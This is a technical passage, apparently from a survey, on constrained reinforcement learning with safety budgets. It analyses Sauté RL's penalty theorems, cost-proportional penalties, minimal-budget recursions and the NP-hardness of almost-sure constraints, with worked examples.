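The first of the proof's two parts shows that $\pi^*$ stays within budget with probability one. Suppose instead that it had a positive probability of going over budget. There are only countably many time steps, so $z_t < 0$ would have positive probability for at least one step $t$. At that step the agent would receive $-\infty$ with positive probability. Discounting multiplies this by $\gamma^t > 0$, so it remains $-\infty$, and the other rewards are bounded above and cannot make up for it. The value of $\pi^*$ would then be $-\infty$, which contradicts the assumption.

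Any other policy that also stays within budget with probability one incurs the penalty with probability zero, so its return is the same under the reshaped and original rewards. The same is true of $\pi^*$. Since $\pi^*$ is at least as good as that policy under the reshaped reward, it is also at least as good under the original one.

The argument uses neither compactness nor continuity. The only difficulty is its premise that an optimal policy with a finite value exists. If every policy has some chance of overspending, every policy has value $-\infty$ and the theorem does not apply. Random noise or too small a budget can cause this. The infinite-penalty problem then gives the same value to a policy that overspends once in a million runs and one that overspends every time, whereas a finite penalty still ranks the first higher.

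This limitation is more serious for some tasks than others. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which applies the construction to training language models under a worst-case cost limit, calls the premise mild and verifiable. It argues that the premise fails when the budget is below the lowest worst-case cost that any available policy can achieve, and that no method could meet such a constraint. This is a fair answer to the objection that the theorem is defective, but the premise is still hard to check for a large task. Verifying it means finding a policy that never overspends, which is most of the original problem.

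### Safety at finite $n$

No theorem in the paper shows that any policy agents actually learn is safe. Those policies come from finite penalties, while the safety result in the third theorem requires an infinite penalty. The second theorem is about finite penalties but does not address safety.

The last column of the table above gives an example. With a penalty of 5, taking the shortcut after rough ground returns $10 - 5 = 5$, which is more than the detour's 4, so the optimal policy always takes the shortcut and goes over budget in half of its runs. A larger penalty would fix this here, but in other tasks no finite penalty is enough.

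Suppose the agent picks a speed $a$ between 0 and 1. It earns a reward of $a$, and with probability $a^2$ it has a crash that exceeds the whole budget and incurs a one-time penalty of $n$. Its expected return is $a - n a^2$, which is greatest at $a = 1/(2n)$.

| Penalty $n$ | Best speed | Probability of overspending | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 0.05 |
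| 50 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 |
| Infinite | 0 | none | 0 |

By the second theorem, the values converge to the infinite-penalty value, and in this case the policies converge too. But for every finite $n$ the optimal policy overspends with positive probability, so the almost-sure constraint holds only in the limit.

In general, the policies need not converge. If two safe routes earn the same return, the optimal policy may alternate between them forever from one penalty to the next, while the value stays fixed. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They argue that a policy for large $n$ approximates the almost-surely safe one well in many practical settings, but that there may be settings where it does not, and that closing the gap would take further assumptions. The values also converge only pointwise, meaning separately for each pair $(s,z)$, with no common rate, so a designer cannot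 use the theorem to determine how large $n$ must be.

Another gap is that the theorems describe exactly optimal policies, while a trained neural network is at best close to optimal. If the penalty is $n = 100$, applied once per overspent run, a policy that overspends in one run out of 10,000 loses only 0.01 of expected return compared with one that never does. Ordinary variation between training runs can easily hide a difference of that size, so a policy can have a nearly optimal return and still break an almost-sure constraint.

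Sootla and colleagues describe their result more strongly in their conference talk slides than in the abstract of the published paper. The slides list "a guarantee for safety almost surely" among the theoretical results. In the abstract, they claim only that the method "moves us closer to" solving the almost-sure problem, which is more accurate. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), an independent paper on a related method, also describes their result cautiously, as convergence of the optimal value functions under regularity assumptions.

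### Which budget the penalty reads

The reward $\tilde r_n$ at step $t$ depends on $z_t$, the budget before subtracting the cost of step $t$. If that cost exceeds the remaining budget, $z_{t+1}$ becomes negative and the first penalty comes at step $t+1$. This delay is harmless in the theory, where runs never end. The experiments use episodes of finite length, so under this formula, exceeding the budget at the last step would bring no penalty.

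In an episode with steps $0$ to $T-1$, no reward under this formula depends on the final budget $z_T$. The agent can therefore exceed its budget on the last step without being penalized, even if the penalty is infinite. This happens in the rough-ground task if the extra step at the goal is removed, so that the run ends with the choice at the junction. After rough ground the agent has $z = 1$, which is not negative, so the shortcut earns the full reward of 10, and the final budget of $-1$ has no effect. The agent learns to take the shortcut every time, just as it would with no safety budget.

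The overspend can't exceed the cost of a single step, since all the earlier steps were within budget. If a step costs at most 1 and the budget is 25, the total can reach 26, which few designers would mind. But if a step can cause a collision that costs 50, the total can reach 75.

The usual remedy is to update the budget first and then choose the reward:

$$\tilde r_n(s_t,z_t,a_t) = \begin{cases} r(s_t,a_t) & \text{if } z_{t+1} \ge 0,\\ -n & \text{if } z_{t+1} < 0. \end{cases}$$

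This reward still depends only on the current state, budget and action, because they determine $z_{t+1}$. Moghimi and Ávila Pires write Sauté's reward this way. The change also removes the reward for the step that overspends, whereas the original formula gives that reward and penalises the agent afterwards. In the rough-ground task, taking the shortcut after rough ground now returns $-5$ instead of $10 - 5 = 5$, so a penalty of 5, previously too small, is enough.

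A single check at the end would also work. The Simmer paper by Sootla and colleagues uses fixed-length episodes and constrains only $z_T$, which is equivalent. A designer could keep the original formula and add one penalty that depends on $z_T$.

OmniSafe (2023), a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, uses the updated budget to choose the reward. Its wrapper subtracts the cost, chooses the reward, and then resets the budget for the next episode, so a breach on the last step incurs the penalty. However, the wrapper attaches the budget to the last state after the reset, so that state shows a full budget even if the run overspent. This matters when a time limit cuts a run short, because many algorithms then add the estimated value of the last state, as if the run had continued. An algorithm that used this state for the estimate would value the rest of an overspent run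 as if none of its budget had been spent.

OmniSafe also tests for $z > 0$, the version that breaks semi-continuity, so a run that uses exactly its budget counts as a breach. With whole-number costs, a safety discount very close to 1 and a budget of 25, the agent can in effect incur a total cost of only 24.

The budget itself is different too. Since OmniSafe discounts the safety cost, it first converts the user's limit $d$ for an episode of $T$ steps into

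$$d' = d \cdot \frac{1-\gamma_c^T}{(1-\gamma_c)\,T},$$

which is the discounted cost of a run that spends $d$ evenly over the episode. (Sootla and colleagues' own setting, $\gamma_c = 1$, would make this formula divide by zero.) With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes 2.5. A run with a cost of 1 on each of its first three steps then counts as overspent, although its total is 3. A run with a cost of 1 on each of its last 500 steps has a discounted total of about 0.65 and passes, although its actual total is 500. A discount closer to 1 reduces the distortion.

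## How large the penalty must be

Suppose an agent in the rough-ground task reaches the junction with 1 unit of budget left. It can take the shortcut for a reward of 10 or the detour for a reward of 4. If it exceeds the budget, it keeps its reward but receives a one-time penalty of $n$. The shortcut is certain to exceed the budget, so its return is $10 - n$. The detour is better when $n$ is greater than 6, which is the extra reward the agent would gain by exceeding the budget.

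The penalty must be larger when overspending is not certain. If the shortcut exceeds the remaining budget with probability $p$, it returns $10 - pn$ on average, so the penalty $n$ has to exceed $6/p$.

| Probability that the shortcut overspends | Penalty must exceed | Tries needed to estimate the average penalty to within 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 600 | about 100 |
| 0.0001 | 60,000 | about 10,000 |

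At each threshold the average penalty per try is 6, which exactly cancels the gain. But the agent has to learn this average from experience. In the last row, it takes the shortcut without penalty 9,999 times out of 10,000 and receives a penalty of 60,000 the other time. The last column gives the number of tries needed for the standard error of the average to fall to 6. The size of the penalty has no effect on the agent until it first exceeds its budget.

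In Sauté, the agent receives a penalty of $n$ at every step after a breach, so the threshold also depends on how many steps remain. If no further reward is at stake and we ignore discounting, a breach with 100 steps left brings a total penalty of $100n$, and a breach with one step left brings only $n$. At $p = 0.01$, an $n$ of just over 6 deters the early breach, but deterring the late one takes more than 600. The deterrent is weakest near the end of an episode, so the last steps determine how large $n$ must be.

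### When some finite penalty is enough

The same comparison works for whole policies. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected reward before penalties, $P(\pi)$ for its probability of overspending, and $J_{\text{safe}}$ for the best expected reward among policies that never overspend. A one-off penalty makes every overspending policy worse than the best safe one if

$$n > \frac{J(\pi) - J_{\text{safe}}}{P(\pi)} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ with } P(\pi) > 0.$$

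In the rough-ground task, always taking the shortcut earns 10 and overspends half the time, while the best safe policy earns 7. The ratio of extra reward to the probability of overspending is $3/0.5 = 6$, as before.

If the task has finitely many states, actions and steps, and at least one policy never overspends, some finite penalty is always enough. For any fixed penalty the agent faces an ordinary MDP, in which some deterministic policy is optimal. There are only finitely many such policies, so among those that can overspend, the largest ratio of gain to breach probability is finite. The penalty needed may still be far too large to use. For example, if a breach requires ten slips in a row, each with a probability of 5%, its probability is about $10^{-13}$, and the penalty must be about 60 trillion to outweigh a gain of 6.

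With a continuous choice of actions, there is no finite threshold if the risk shrinks faster than the gain as the agent becomes more careful. In the earlier example, where a speed of $a$ earns $a$ and leads to a crash with probability $a^2$, the ratio of gain to risk is $1/a$, which grows without limit as the speed approaches zero. If the probability of a crash were $a$ instead, the ratio would be 1 at every speed, and any penalty above 1 would make the agent stand still.

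### Very large penalties in practice

According to Sauté's theorems, the penalty $n$ should be as large as possible, but training limits how large it can be. Sootla and colleagues trained Sauté with six values of $n$ on the double pendulum, with a budget of 40 and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) as the underlying algorithm. They trained five policies for each value and tested each on 100 runs. The table gives the mean and, in brackets, the 5% and 95% quantiles.

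| Penalty $n$ | Reward | Safety cost (budget 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 (61.5–86.7) | 37.6 (32.5–39.7) |
| 10 | 71.7 (64.3–83.0) | 38.4 (36.8–39.5) |
| 100 | 79.3 (72.7–91.2) | 37.7 (35.9–39.7) |
| 1,000 | 84.0 (80.2–89.2) | 38.2 (37.1–39.4) |
| 10,000 | 79.0 (67.2–86.7) | 38.1 (36.9–39.5) |
| 100,000 | 76.4 (67.2–85.8) | 37.9 (36.2–39.5) |

Even $n = 0$ keeps at least 95% of runs within budget, because the penalty replaces the reward. An agent that overspends under $n = 0$ therefore receives no reward for the rest of the episode, which is already a substantial loss on a task where each step gives a reward of up to about 1.

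The safety costs barely change from row to row, and the quantiles cannot show rare breaches, since up to 25 of the 500 runs could lie above the 95% mark. Sootla and colleagues also plotted individual outliers. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outliers in safety cost, while raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 added outliers in both cost and reward. The average reward was highest at $n = 1{,}000$, five times the value they used in their other experiments on this task. The exact position of this peak is unreliable, because each row covers only five trained policies and they describe the differences as not large.

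They attribute the deterioration to numerical issues, because the ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 while the penalty is in the thousands. This explanation is plausible, though they did not test it. The algorithm trains a neural network to predict returns by minimising squared errors. At $n = 100{,}000$, a 1% error in predicting a single penalty is an error of 1,000, while the returns of good and bad policies that stay within budget differ by perhaps 10 or 20. Training therefore mostly reduces errors in the overspent states, where the agent's choices no longer matter.

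A suitable $n$ depends on the scale of the reward, so a value that works on one task may not work on another. Sootla and colleagues mention this difficulty in their robot navigation tests, where the tasks come with rewards close to zero at each step. Such small rewards suit TRPO but make it harder to add a penalty.

### Charging an overspent run for its cost

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, charge a run in proportion to its cost instead of a flat amount. Their agent observes the cost it has accumulated so far, $y_t$, which starts at 0 and grows by $c_t$ at each step. For a fixed budget and undiscounted costs, this is the same information as the remaining budget, since $z_t = d - y_t$. The reward is

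$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } y_{t+1} \le d,\\ r_t - \lambda\, y_{t+1}/\gamma^t & \text{if } y_t \le d < y_{t+1},\\ r_t - \lambda\, c_t/\gamma^t & \text{if } y_t > d. \end{cases}$$

At the step that crosses the limit, the agent pays $\lambda$ times everything it has spent so far. After that it pays $\lambda$ times each further cost. Dividing by $\gamma^t$ cancels the discount that the return applies later, so a run with total cost $C$ keeps its full return if $C \le d$ and loses exactly $\lambda C$ if $C > d$. (The division also makes the reward depend on the step number, which is not part of their state. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it multiplies a charge at step 200 by about 7.5.)

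An agent that has overspent still has a reason to avoid further cost, which it would not have under Sauté's flat penalty. Jiang and colleagues also study two variants, one that penalizes only the excess over the budget and one that gives every overspent run the same penalty. The table compares these with the Lagrangian penalty for a budget of 25 and $\lambda = 1$.

| Charge on a run | Total cost 10 | Total cost 26 | Total cost 100 |
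|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian: $\lambda(C-d)$, on every run | −15 (a credit) | 1 | 75 |
| $\lambda C$, if the run overspends | 0 | 26 | 100 |
| $\lambda(C-d)$, if the run overspends | 0 | 1 | 75 |
| A fixed amount $n$, if the run overspends | 0 | $n$ | $n$ |

The Lagrangian credit lets runs that use little of the safety budget make up for runs that use too much. The other three penalties give no credit, so using less of the budget in one run does not reduce the penalty for exceeding it in another.

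### The bounds on λ

Jiang and colleagues derive their bounds from one short argument. Let $\Psi^*$ be the best expected return when the agent ignores safety, and $\bar\Psi$ the best among policies that never overspend. The best policy under the penalty must score at least $\bar\Psi$, because a policy that never overspends pays no penalty and is available to the agent. Its return before the penalty is at most $\Psi^*$. The expected penalty can therefore be no more than the difference:

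$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[C \cdot \mathbf{1}\{C > d\}\big] \le \Psi^* - \bar\Psi,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{C > d\}$ is 1 for an overspent run and 0 otherwise. A larger $\lambda$ leaves less room for cost in overspent runs.

For a chance constraint with tolerance $\delta$, note that every overspent run costs more than $d$. The probability of overspending is therefore at most $(\Psi^* - \bar\Psi)/(\lambda d)$, and the constraint holds if

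$$\lambda \ge \frac{\Psi^* - \bar\Psi}{\delta\, d}.$$

To satisfy the expected-cost constraint, the overspent runs can add no more to the average cost than the other runs leave unused from the budget $d$. Let $\phi$ be $d$ minus the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[C \cdot \mathbf{1}\{C \le d\}]$ that any policy can reach. The average cost stays within $d$ if $\lambda \ge (\Psi^* - \bar\Psi)/\phi$.

In the rough-ground task, $\Psi^* = 10$, $\bar\Psi = 7$ and $d = 3$. The runs within budget contribute most to the average cost when the agent takes the detour after rough ground and the shortcut after smooth ground. Every run then costs 2, so $\phi = 3 - 2 = 1$ and the expected-cost bound is $\lambda \ge 3$. The chance bound is $\lambda \ge 3/(3\delta) = 1/\delta$, which is 100 for a tolerance of $\delta = 1\%$.

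Both bounds are larger than necessary. After rough ground, the shortcut brings the total cost to 4 and returns $10 - 4\lambda$, while the detour returns 4, so the agent stops going over budget once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.5. The expected-cost bound also does not always exist. With a budget of 2 instead of 3, the same safe policy uses its whole budget in every run, so $\phi = 0$ and the formula gives no finite value, although the true threshold is still 1.5. Either bound would be hard for a designer to compute, because $\bar\Psi$ is the value of the almost-sure problem.

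For the tail, Jiang and colleagues use the variant that charges $\lambda(C-d)$ to overspent runs. They prove that its best policy is also the best policy under a limit on the average excess,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - d, 0)\big] \le \beta, \quad \text{for some } \beta \le \frac{\Psi^* - \bar\Psi}{\lambda}.$$

They call this a CVaR constraint. The constrained quantity is not quite the CVaR defined earlier, but constraining it also bounds that CVaR, since setting $\nu = d$ in the CVaR formula shows that $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d + \beta/(1-\alpha)$. For the ten example costs in the first section, the average excess over 25 is 9.5, so at $\alpha = 0.8$ the bound is $25 + 9.5/0.2 = 72.5$, which happens to equal the exact CVaR. The fixed-charge variant has a similar link to chance constraints. In both cases the designer picks $\lambda$ and learns afterwards which limit it corresponds to.

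### Feasible but not optimal

For the expected-cost constraint, the theorem guarantees only that the policy is feasible, meaning that it satisfies the constraint. At $\lambda = 3$ the agent in the rough-ground task earns 7 at an average cost of 2. Always taking the shortcut also satisfies the constraint and earns 10. The penalty was unnecessary in this case, since an agent with $\lambda = 0$ would have found that policy.

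Tuning $\lambda$ does not solve the problem in general. Suppose the budget is 2.5. Below $\lambda = 1.5$, the agent always takes the shortcut, at an average cost of 3, which is over the budget. Above 1.5, it earns 7 at an average cost of 2. The best policy under the average limit always takes the shortcut after smooth ground and takes it half the time after rough ground, which costs 2.5 on average and earns 8.5. No $\lambda$ makes the penalised agent prefer this mixture. At exactly 1.5, the mixture is only one of many equally good policies.

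Compared with a Lagrangian multiplier, the penalty on overspent runs has a real advantage, which the original budget of 3 brings out:

| $\lambda$ | Lagrangian charge | Charge of $\lambda C$ on overspent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Always the shortcut, reward 10 | Always the shortcut, reward 10 |
| 1.5 to 3 | Always the shortcut, reward 10 | Shortcut only after smooth ground, reward 7 |
| Above 3 | Always the detour, reward 4 | Shortcut only after smooth ground, reward 7 |

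A Lagrangian multiplier that is too high makes the agent avoid cost even when it has plenty of budget left. The penalty on overspent runs does not have this effect, however large it is, at least if the agent optimises perfectly.

*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the work, goes further. It argues that at the same $\lambda$ its penalty tends to produce a lower cost than a Lagrangian one, and so reaches safe policies at a lower $\lambda$. Its example has three routes and a cost limit of 4. Two routes earn 8 at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. The policy must take each route with a probability of at least 10%. The paper's method brings the average cost within the limit at $\lambda = 1.1$, while the Lagrangian method needs $\lambda = 2.6$ to reach the same policy,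 which has an average reward of 4.

The Lagrangian agent can also be the one that needs the smaller penalty. Suppose that the limit is 3, and that a risky action earns 10 and costs 3 or 4 with equal probability, while a safe action earns 4 at no cost. The Lagrangian agent gives up the risky action once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.7, because it is penalized for all of the cost. The agent that is penalized only in runs that exceed the limit keeps taking the risky action until $\lambda$ reaches 3.

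Jiang and colleagues also use the three routes to argue that Sauté's infinite penalty is too conservative, because it earns only 3. But they exempted Sauté from the 10% rule, which forces the other two methods onto the over-limit routes in a fifth of their runs. Without the rule, both would settle on the third route at the values of $\lambda$ above and also earn 3. The best policy under the average limit would take a high-reward route half the time and the third route the other half, earning 5.5 on average.

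### Safe DQN and Safe SAC

Jiang and colleagues built the penalty into two standard algorithms. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the return of each action and usually take the one with the highest estimate. Safe DQN adds the accumulated cost to the state and relies entirely on the penalty to discourage exceeding the budget. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns a randomised policy and adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. Safe SAC combines the penalty with two other safeguards. It picks only actions for which the cost so far plus a learned estimate of future cost stays within budget, and when the current policy is unsafe, it updates the policy to reduce cost instead of raising reward.

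In both algorithms $\lambda$ starts at 2. After each batch in which every episode stays below the limit, the algorithm multiplies $\lambda$ by 0.95, down to a floor of 0.1, to avoid needless caution. The pseudocode has no step that raises $\lambda$ again. In the rough-ground task with a budget of 2.5, a perfect learner would stay safe through the first five reductions. The sixth would lower $\lambda$ from 1.55 to 1.47, and from then on the learner would always take the shortcut and exceed the limit on average.

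The first test is an 8-by-8 grid with 18 pits. The agent earns 100 for reaching the goal, loses 1 per step, and moves at random 5% of the time. Each pit adds between 1 and 1.5 to a safety total, which must average no more than 2. Safe DQN and Safe SAC reached similar rewards and met the limit after about 1,000 of 25,000 episodes. A method based on Lyapunov functions, which turns the limit into a condition on each action, earned more reward, but its average total was more than twice the limit. Another method, which estimates the total so far from the current state, also failed to meet the limit.

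Safe DQN did less well on larger problems. When crossing a plane with a puddle in the middle, it always kept to the limit of 8 steps in the puddle but never reached the goal. It also failed to complete a simulated motorway merge. Safe SAC succeeded on both tasks. Jiang and colleagues attribute Safe DQN's failures to the size of the enlarged state space. The conference version adds two robot navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium with a limit of 15. Safe SAC earned the highest reward among the methods that met this limit, while CPO earned about as much but exceeded it.

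These results are weak evidence about the penalty itself, because Safe SAC also filters its actions. With the filter and the accumulated cost but no penalty, it was safe but too cautious on a simulated motorway. On the grid, only the full combination earned a high reward and met the limit. The benchmarks include neither the plain Lagrangian method nor Sauté. In the CVaR tests, Safe SAC did about as well as WCSAC, a specialised algorithm, or slightly better, but Jiang and colleagues describe the setting as almost risk-neutral, so the comparison hardly tests the tail.

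They also held $\lambda$ fixed at 0, 0.001, 1, 5 and 10. On the grid, 1, 5 and 10 all worked, while 0.001 had almost the same effect as no penalty. On the motorway, 1 worked well, and larger values allowed almost no violations. They acknowledge that the starting value and the floor may need tuning for each task.

### Penalties that adapt

Later methods adjust the penalty during training. *CCPO* (conservatively constrained policy optimization) keeps Sauté's budget-augmented MDP but replaces the fixed penalty with adaptive penalty factors. It also adds a term to the reward, called a Safety Promotion Function. The method is intended to remedy unstable constraint satisfaction and slow convergence.

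Moghimi and Ávila Pires learn the penalty as a Lagrangian multiplier, but apply it only to the excess over the budget. They use the usual Lagrangian update, but replace the average violation with the average excess minus a small positive tolerance $\epsilon$. Without the tolerance, $\lambda$ could never fall, because the excess of a run is never negative. In a task like the one with the adjustable speed, where every finite penalty leaves some risk, $\lambda$ would keep growing. With the tolerance, it can settle where the average excess equals $\epsilon$. They learn a separate $\lambda$ for each starting budget, since the penalty needed to deter overspending depends on that budget.

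One experiment compares two versions of the agent on CarGoal1, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals among hazards. Both versions saw their remaining budget and learned a multiplier for a budget of 25 alone. The one difference was that the first was penalized only for cost above the budget and the second for all of its cost, as in an ordinary Lagrangian method.

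| Multiplier applies to | Average return | Average cost | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Excess over the budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |

Showing the agent its remaining budget was therefore not enough to keep it within the limit, and the form of the penalty accounted for most of the difference. The second agent still exceeded its budget in about 7 runs in 1,000. On average it used less than an eighth of the budget, so its learned penalty may have been larger than it needed to be to enforce the limit.

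## How much budget is enough, and how hard the problem is to solve

A penalty affects the agent only after a run has gone over budget. If the designer can work out beforehand which actions might put a run over budget, the agent can avoid them, and the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty size. In a small task, this requires one number for each pair of state and action.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* defines the minimal budget $k^*(s,a)$ as the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and, if it acts well afterward, be certain of finishing within budget. A policy that observes the state and the remaining budget $z$ satisfies the almost-sure constraint exactly when it never takes an action with $k^*(s,a) > z$. Because $k^*$ does not depend on the safety budget $d$, the designer can compute it once and use it for any $d$.

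In the paper's setting, each step causes either one unit of damage or none, and every run eventually reaches a final state. The minimal budget then satisfies a recursion that resembles the Bellman equation:

$$k^*(s,a) = \max_{s' \text{ possible}} \Big[ \mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k^*(s',a') \Big].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s')$ is 1 if the step from $s$ to $s'$ can cause damage and 0 if it cannot. The maximum covers every next state that can occur, since a guarantee has to hold for the worst outcome. The minimum is over the next action because the agent chooses it. The probabilities do not appear, so a 1% chance of damage counts as much as a 99% chance.

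### A three-state example

A robot starts at a dock and has to reach a goal, where the run ends. The robot can take a ledge or a road. The ledge leads straight to the goal 99 times in 100. Otherwise, the robot falls onto a ramp and suffers one unit of damage. The road leads to the ramp without damage. On the ramp, the robot can rush, which gets it to the goal with one unit of damage, or creep. Creeping gets it to the goal unharmed half the time. Otherwise, it slips, suffers one unit of damage and is still on the ramp.

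To find the minimal budgets, set every value to zero and apply the recursion repeatedly until nothing changes.

| State and action | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock, ledge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dock, road | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp, rush | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp, creep | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In round 2, for example, the worst outcome of taking the ledge is a fall, which uses 1 unit of budget and leaves the robot on the ramp. The better action there needed 1 unit in round 1, so the total is 2.

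With a budget of 1, the robot has to take the road and then rush, and every run uses the whole budget. With a budget of 2, it may take the ledge. If it falls, it has 1 left and must rush, which uses the rest, so its average damage is $0.01 \times 2 = 0.02$. The ledge causes far less damage on average than the road but requires twice the budget.

The paper proves that this procedure converges to $k^*$. The procedure has to start from zero because the recursion has other solutions, such as $k^*$ with 1 added to every value, including the goal's. The minimal budget can also be infinite. If the robot could not rush, it might slip any number of times, and the value for creeping would rise by 1 in every round.

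The smaller of the two values at the dock is 1, so the robot has a safe policy only if its budget is at least 1. In a finite task of this kind, comparing the budget with that value also determines whether an optimal policy with a finite value exists, which the third theorem in *Sauté RL* assumes. The recursion also works for costs of other sizes if the step's largest possible cost replaces the indicator.

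### Learning the minimal budget from samples

Since the recursion uses only the list of possible outcomes, a learner need not estimate their probabilities. It has to see each possible outcome at least once. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* assumes a sampler, such as a simulator, that can try any action in any state. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least $\mu$, then

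$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu}\,\ln\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}$$

tries of each state-action pair reveal all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For the robot, with $\mu = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 658 tries per pair. A task with 100 states and 4 actions needs 1,429, because the size of the task enters only through the logarithm.

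Learning a nearly optimal policy with the same kind of sampler takes on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ tries per pair, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted loss of return. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about 100 million tries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Learning the minimal budget takes far fewer tries, and once the agent knows that budget, it can search for a good policy among only the safe ones.

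The weak point is $\mu$, which the designer has to know or guess. If the robot fell from the ledge once in a million times, it would need about 6.6 million tries. Too few tries also lead to errors on the dangerous side, since an unseen outcome can only lower the estimate. After 100 tries of the ledge, the chance of never having seen a fall is 37%. The learner would then put the minimal budget of the ledge at zero, and the robot would take it with no budget left. The sampler must also try harmful actions, which is rarely acceptable outside a simulator. (Some methods for budget-conditioned policies learn similar safe sets from recorded data instead.)

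### Anytime constraints and the removal of risky actions

Knowing which actions are safe does not tell the agent which of them earn the most reward. McMahan and Zhu solve both problems together for anytime constraints, which are the same as almost-sure constraints when costs are never negative. Their method works forwards through a run of $H$ steps:

1. Begin with the starting state and a total cost of zero.
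2. For each pair of state and total cost, keep only the actions that cannot take the total over the budget at this step, whatever cost they turn out to have.
3. Add every pair that these actions could lead to, and repeat for the next step.

The result is an ordinary MDP with no constraint and no penalty. Any standard planning or learning algorithm can solve it, and McMahan and Zhu prove that its best policy is also the best for the constrained problem.

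The test in step 2 checks only the next step, so the construction can contain dead ends. If the robot has a budget of 1, the ledge passes the test, because a fall does only one unit of damage. But after a fall the robot is on the ramp with no budget left, and both rushing and creeping could do further damage. With no permitted action, this pair of state and remaining budget has a value of $-\infty$. Planning backwards from the end of the run carries that value back to the ledge, so the robot takes the road. The minimal budget rules out the ledge at once, since the ledge needs 2 and the robot has only 1. If every state has an action that does no damage, there are no dead ends.

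Planning takes time of order $H S^2 A\, n D$. Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $n$ is the largest number of different costs a single action can have, and $D$ is the largest number of different totals the agent could face at any one step. Planning without a budget takes time of order $HS^2A$, so tracking the budget multiplies the work by about $nD$.

### Why the precision of the costs matters

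Suppose a task has 100 states, a budget of 25, and a cost of 0 or 1 at each step. While the agent is within budget, its total cost so far is a whole number from 0 to 25, so at any step there are at most $100 \times 26 = 2{,}600$ pairs of state and total. Planning takes about 52 times as long as it would without a budget, which is easily manageable.

Now suppose that at each step the agent can either use none of its budget or use a set amount, which is 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on. Every combination of choices gives a different total, so the number of possible totals doubles with each step, reaching 1,024 after 10 steps and more than a billion after 30. All of these totals are below 1, so the budget of 25 rules out none of them.

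In the second case, the costs need one more binary digit at each step. For a single constraint, McMahan and Zhu prove that $D$ is at most $H \cdot 2^{k+1}$, where $k$ is the number of bits needed to write down the costs. If $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the size of the task, planning takes polynomial time. They add that the method is polynomial in any real system because real computers store numbers with fixed precision. But with 32 bits the factor $2^{k+1}$ is about 8.6 billion, and they concede that the method can require too much computation to be practical when $k$ is large.

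Sauté avoids this form of the problem because its neural network takes the remaining budget as a continuous input and can generalise between nearby values. However, Sauté is not guaranteed to find the best policy or a safe one.

### Hardness

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty, because the problem includes the knapsack problem as a special case. The goal in the knapsack problem is to choose items with the highest total value while keeping their total weight within a limit. McMahan and Zhu turn it into a task with one state and two actions. At each step the agent either takes the next item, adding its value to the reward and its weight to the safety cost, or leaves it. The best policy within budget therefore solves the knapsack problem.

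The knapsack problem is NP-hard, meaning a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve many other problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm. The constrained problem is therefore NP-hard too, even with one state, two actions and deterministic whole-number costs. It is still practical to solve when the numbers are small, as in the task with 2,600 pairs.

McMahan (2025) notes in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that linear programming finds the best policy under an expected-cost constraint in polynomial time if the policy may choose its actions at random. When every run must stay within budget, the constraint is harder to satisfy and the best policy is harder to compute.

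With two budgets, even finding a safe policy is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu prove this by reduction from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two halves with equal sums. Each budget starts at half of the total, and at each step the agent subtracts the next number from one of the budgets. A safe policy exists exactly when an equal split does. The recursion for the minimal budget doesn't help, since one action may need less of the first budget but more of the second than another, and then there is no single smallest pair of budgets.

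### Approximations that allow a small overspend

McMahan and Zhu limit the growth in the number of possible cost totals by letting the agent exceed its budget by a small amount $\epsilon$. They round every cost down to a multiple of a unit $\ell$ and then plan as before. Rounding undercounts each step's cost by less than $\ell$, so over $H$ steps a policy that stays within budget on the rounded costs exceeds the true budget by less than $H\ell$. Setting $\ell = \epsilon/H$ keeps the excess below $\epsilon$. The resulting policy also earns at least as much reward as the best safe policy, because every safe policy stays within budget on the rounded costs.

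For a run of 100 steps with a budget of 25 and $\epsilon = 1$, the rounding unit is 0.01, which gives at most 2,501 rounded totals. In general, planning takes polynomial time as long as the largest single cost is not enormous compared with the size of the task.

A designer who cannot accept any excess can run the same algorithm with a budget of 24, so that the true total stays within 25. The reward guarantee is then weaker, because it is relative to the best policy for a budget of 24. If the only rewarding action uses a budget of exactly 25, the best policy for 24 earns no reward. Even an arbitrarily small change in the budget can cause such a jump in the best achievable reward.

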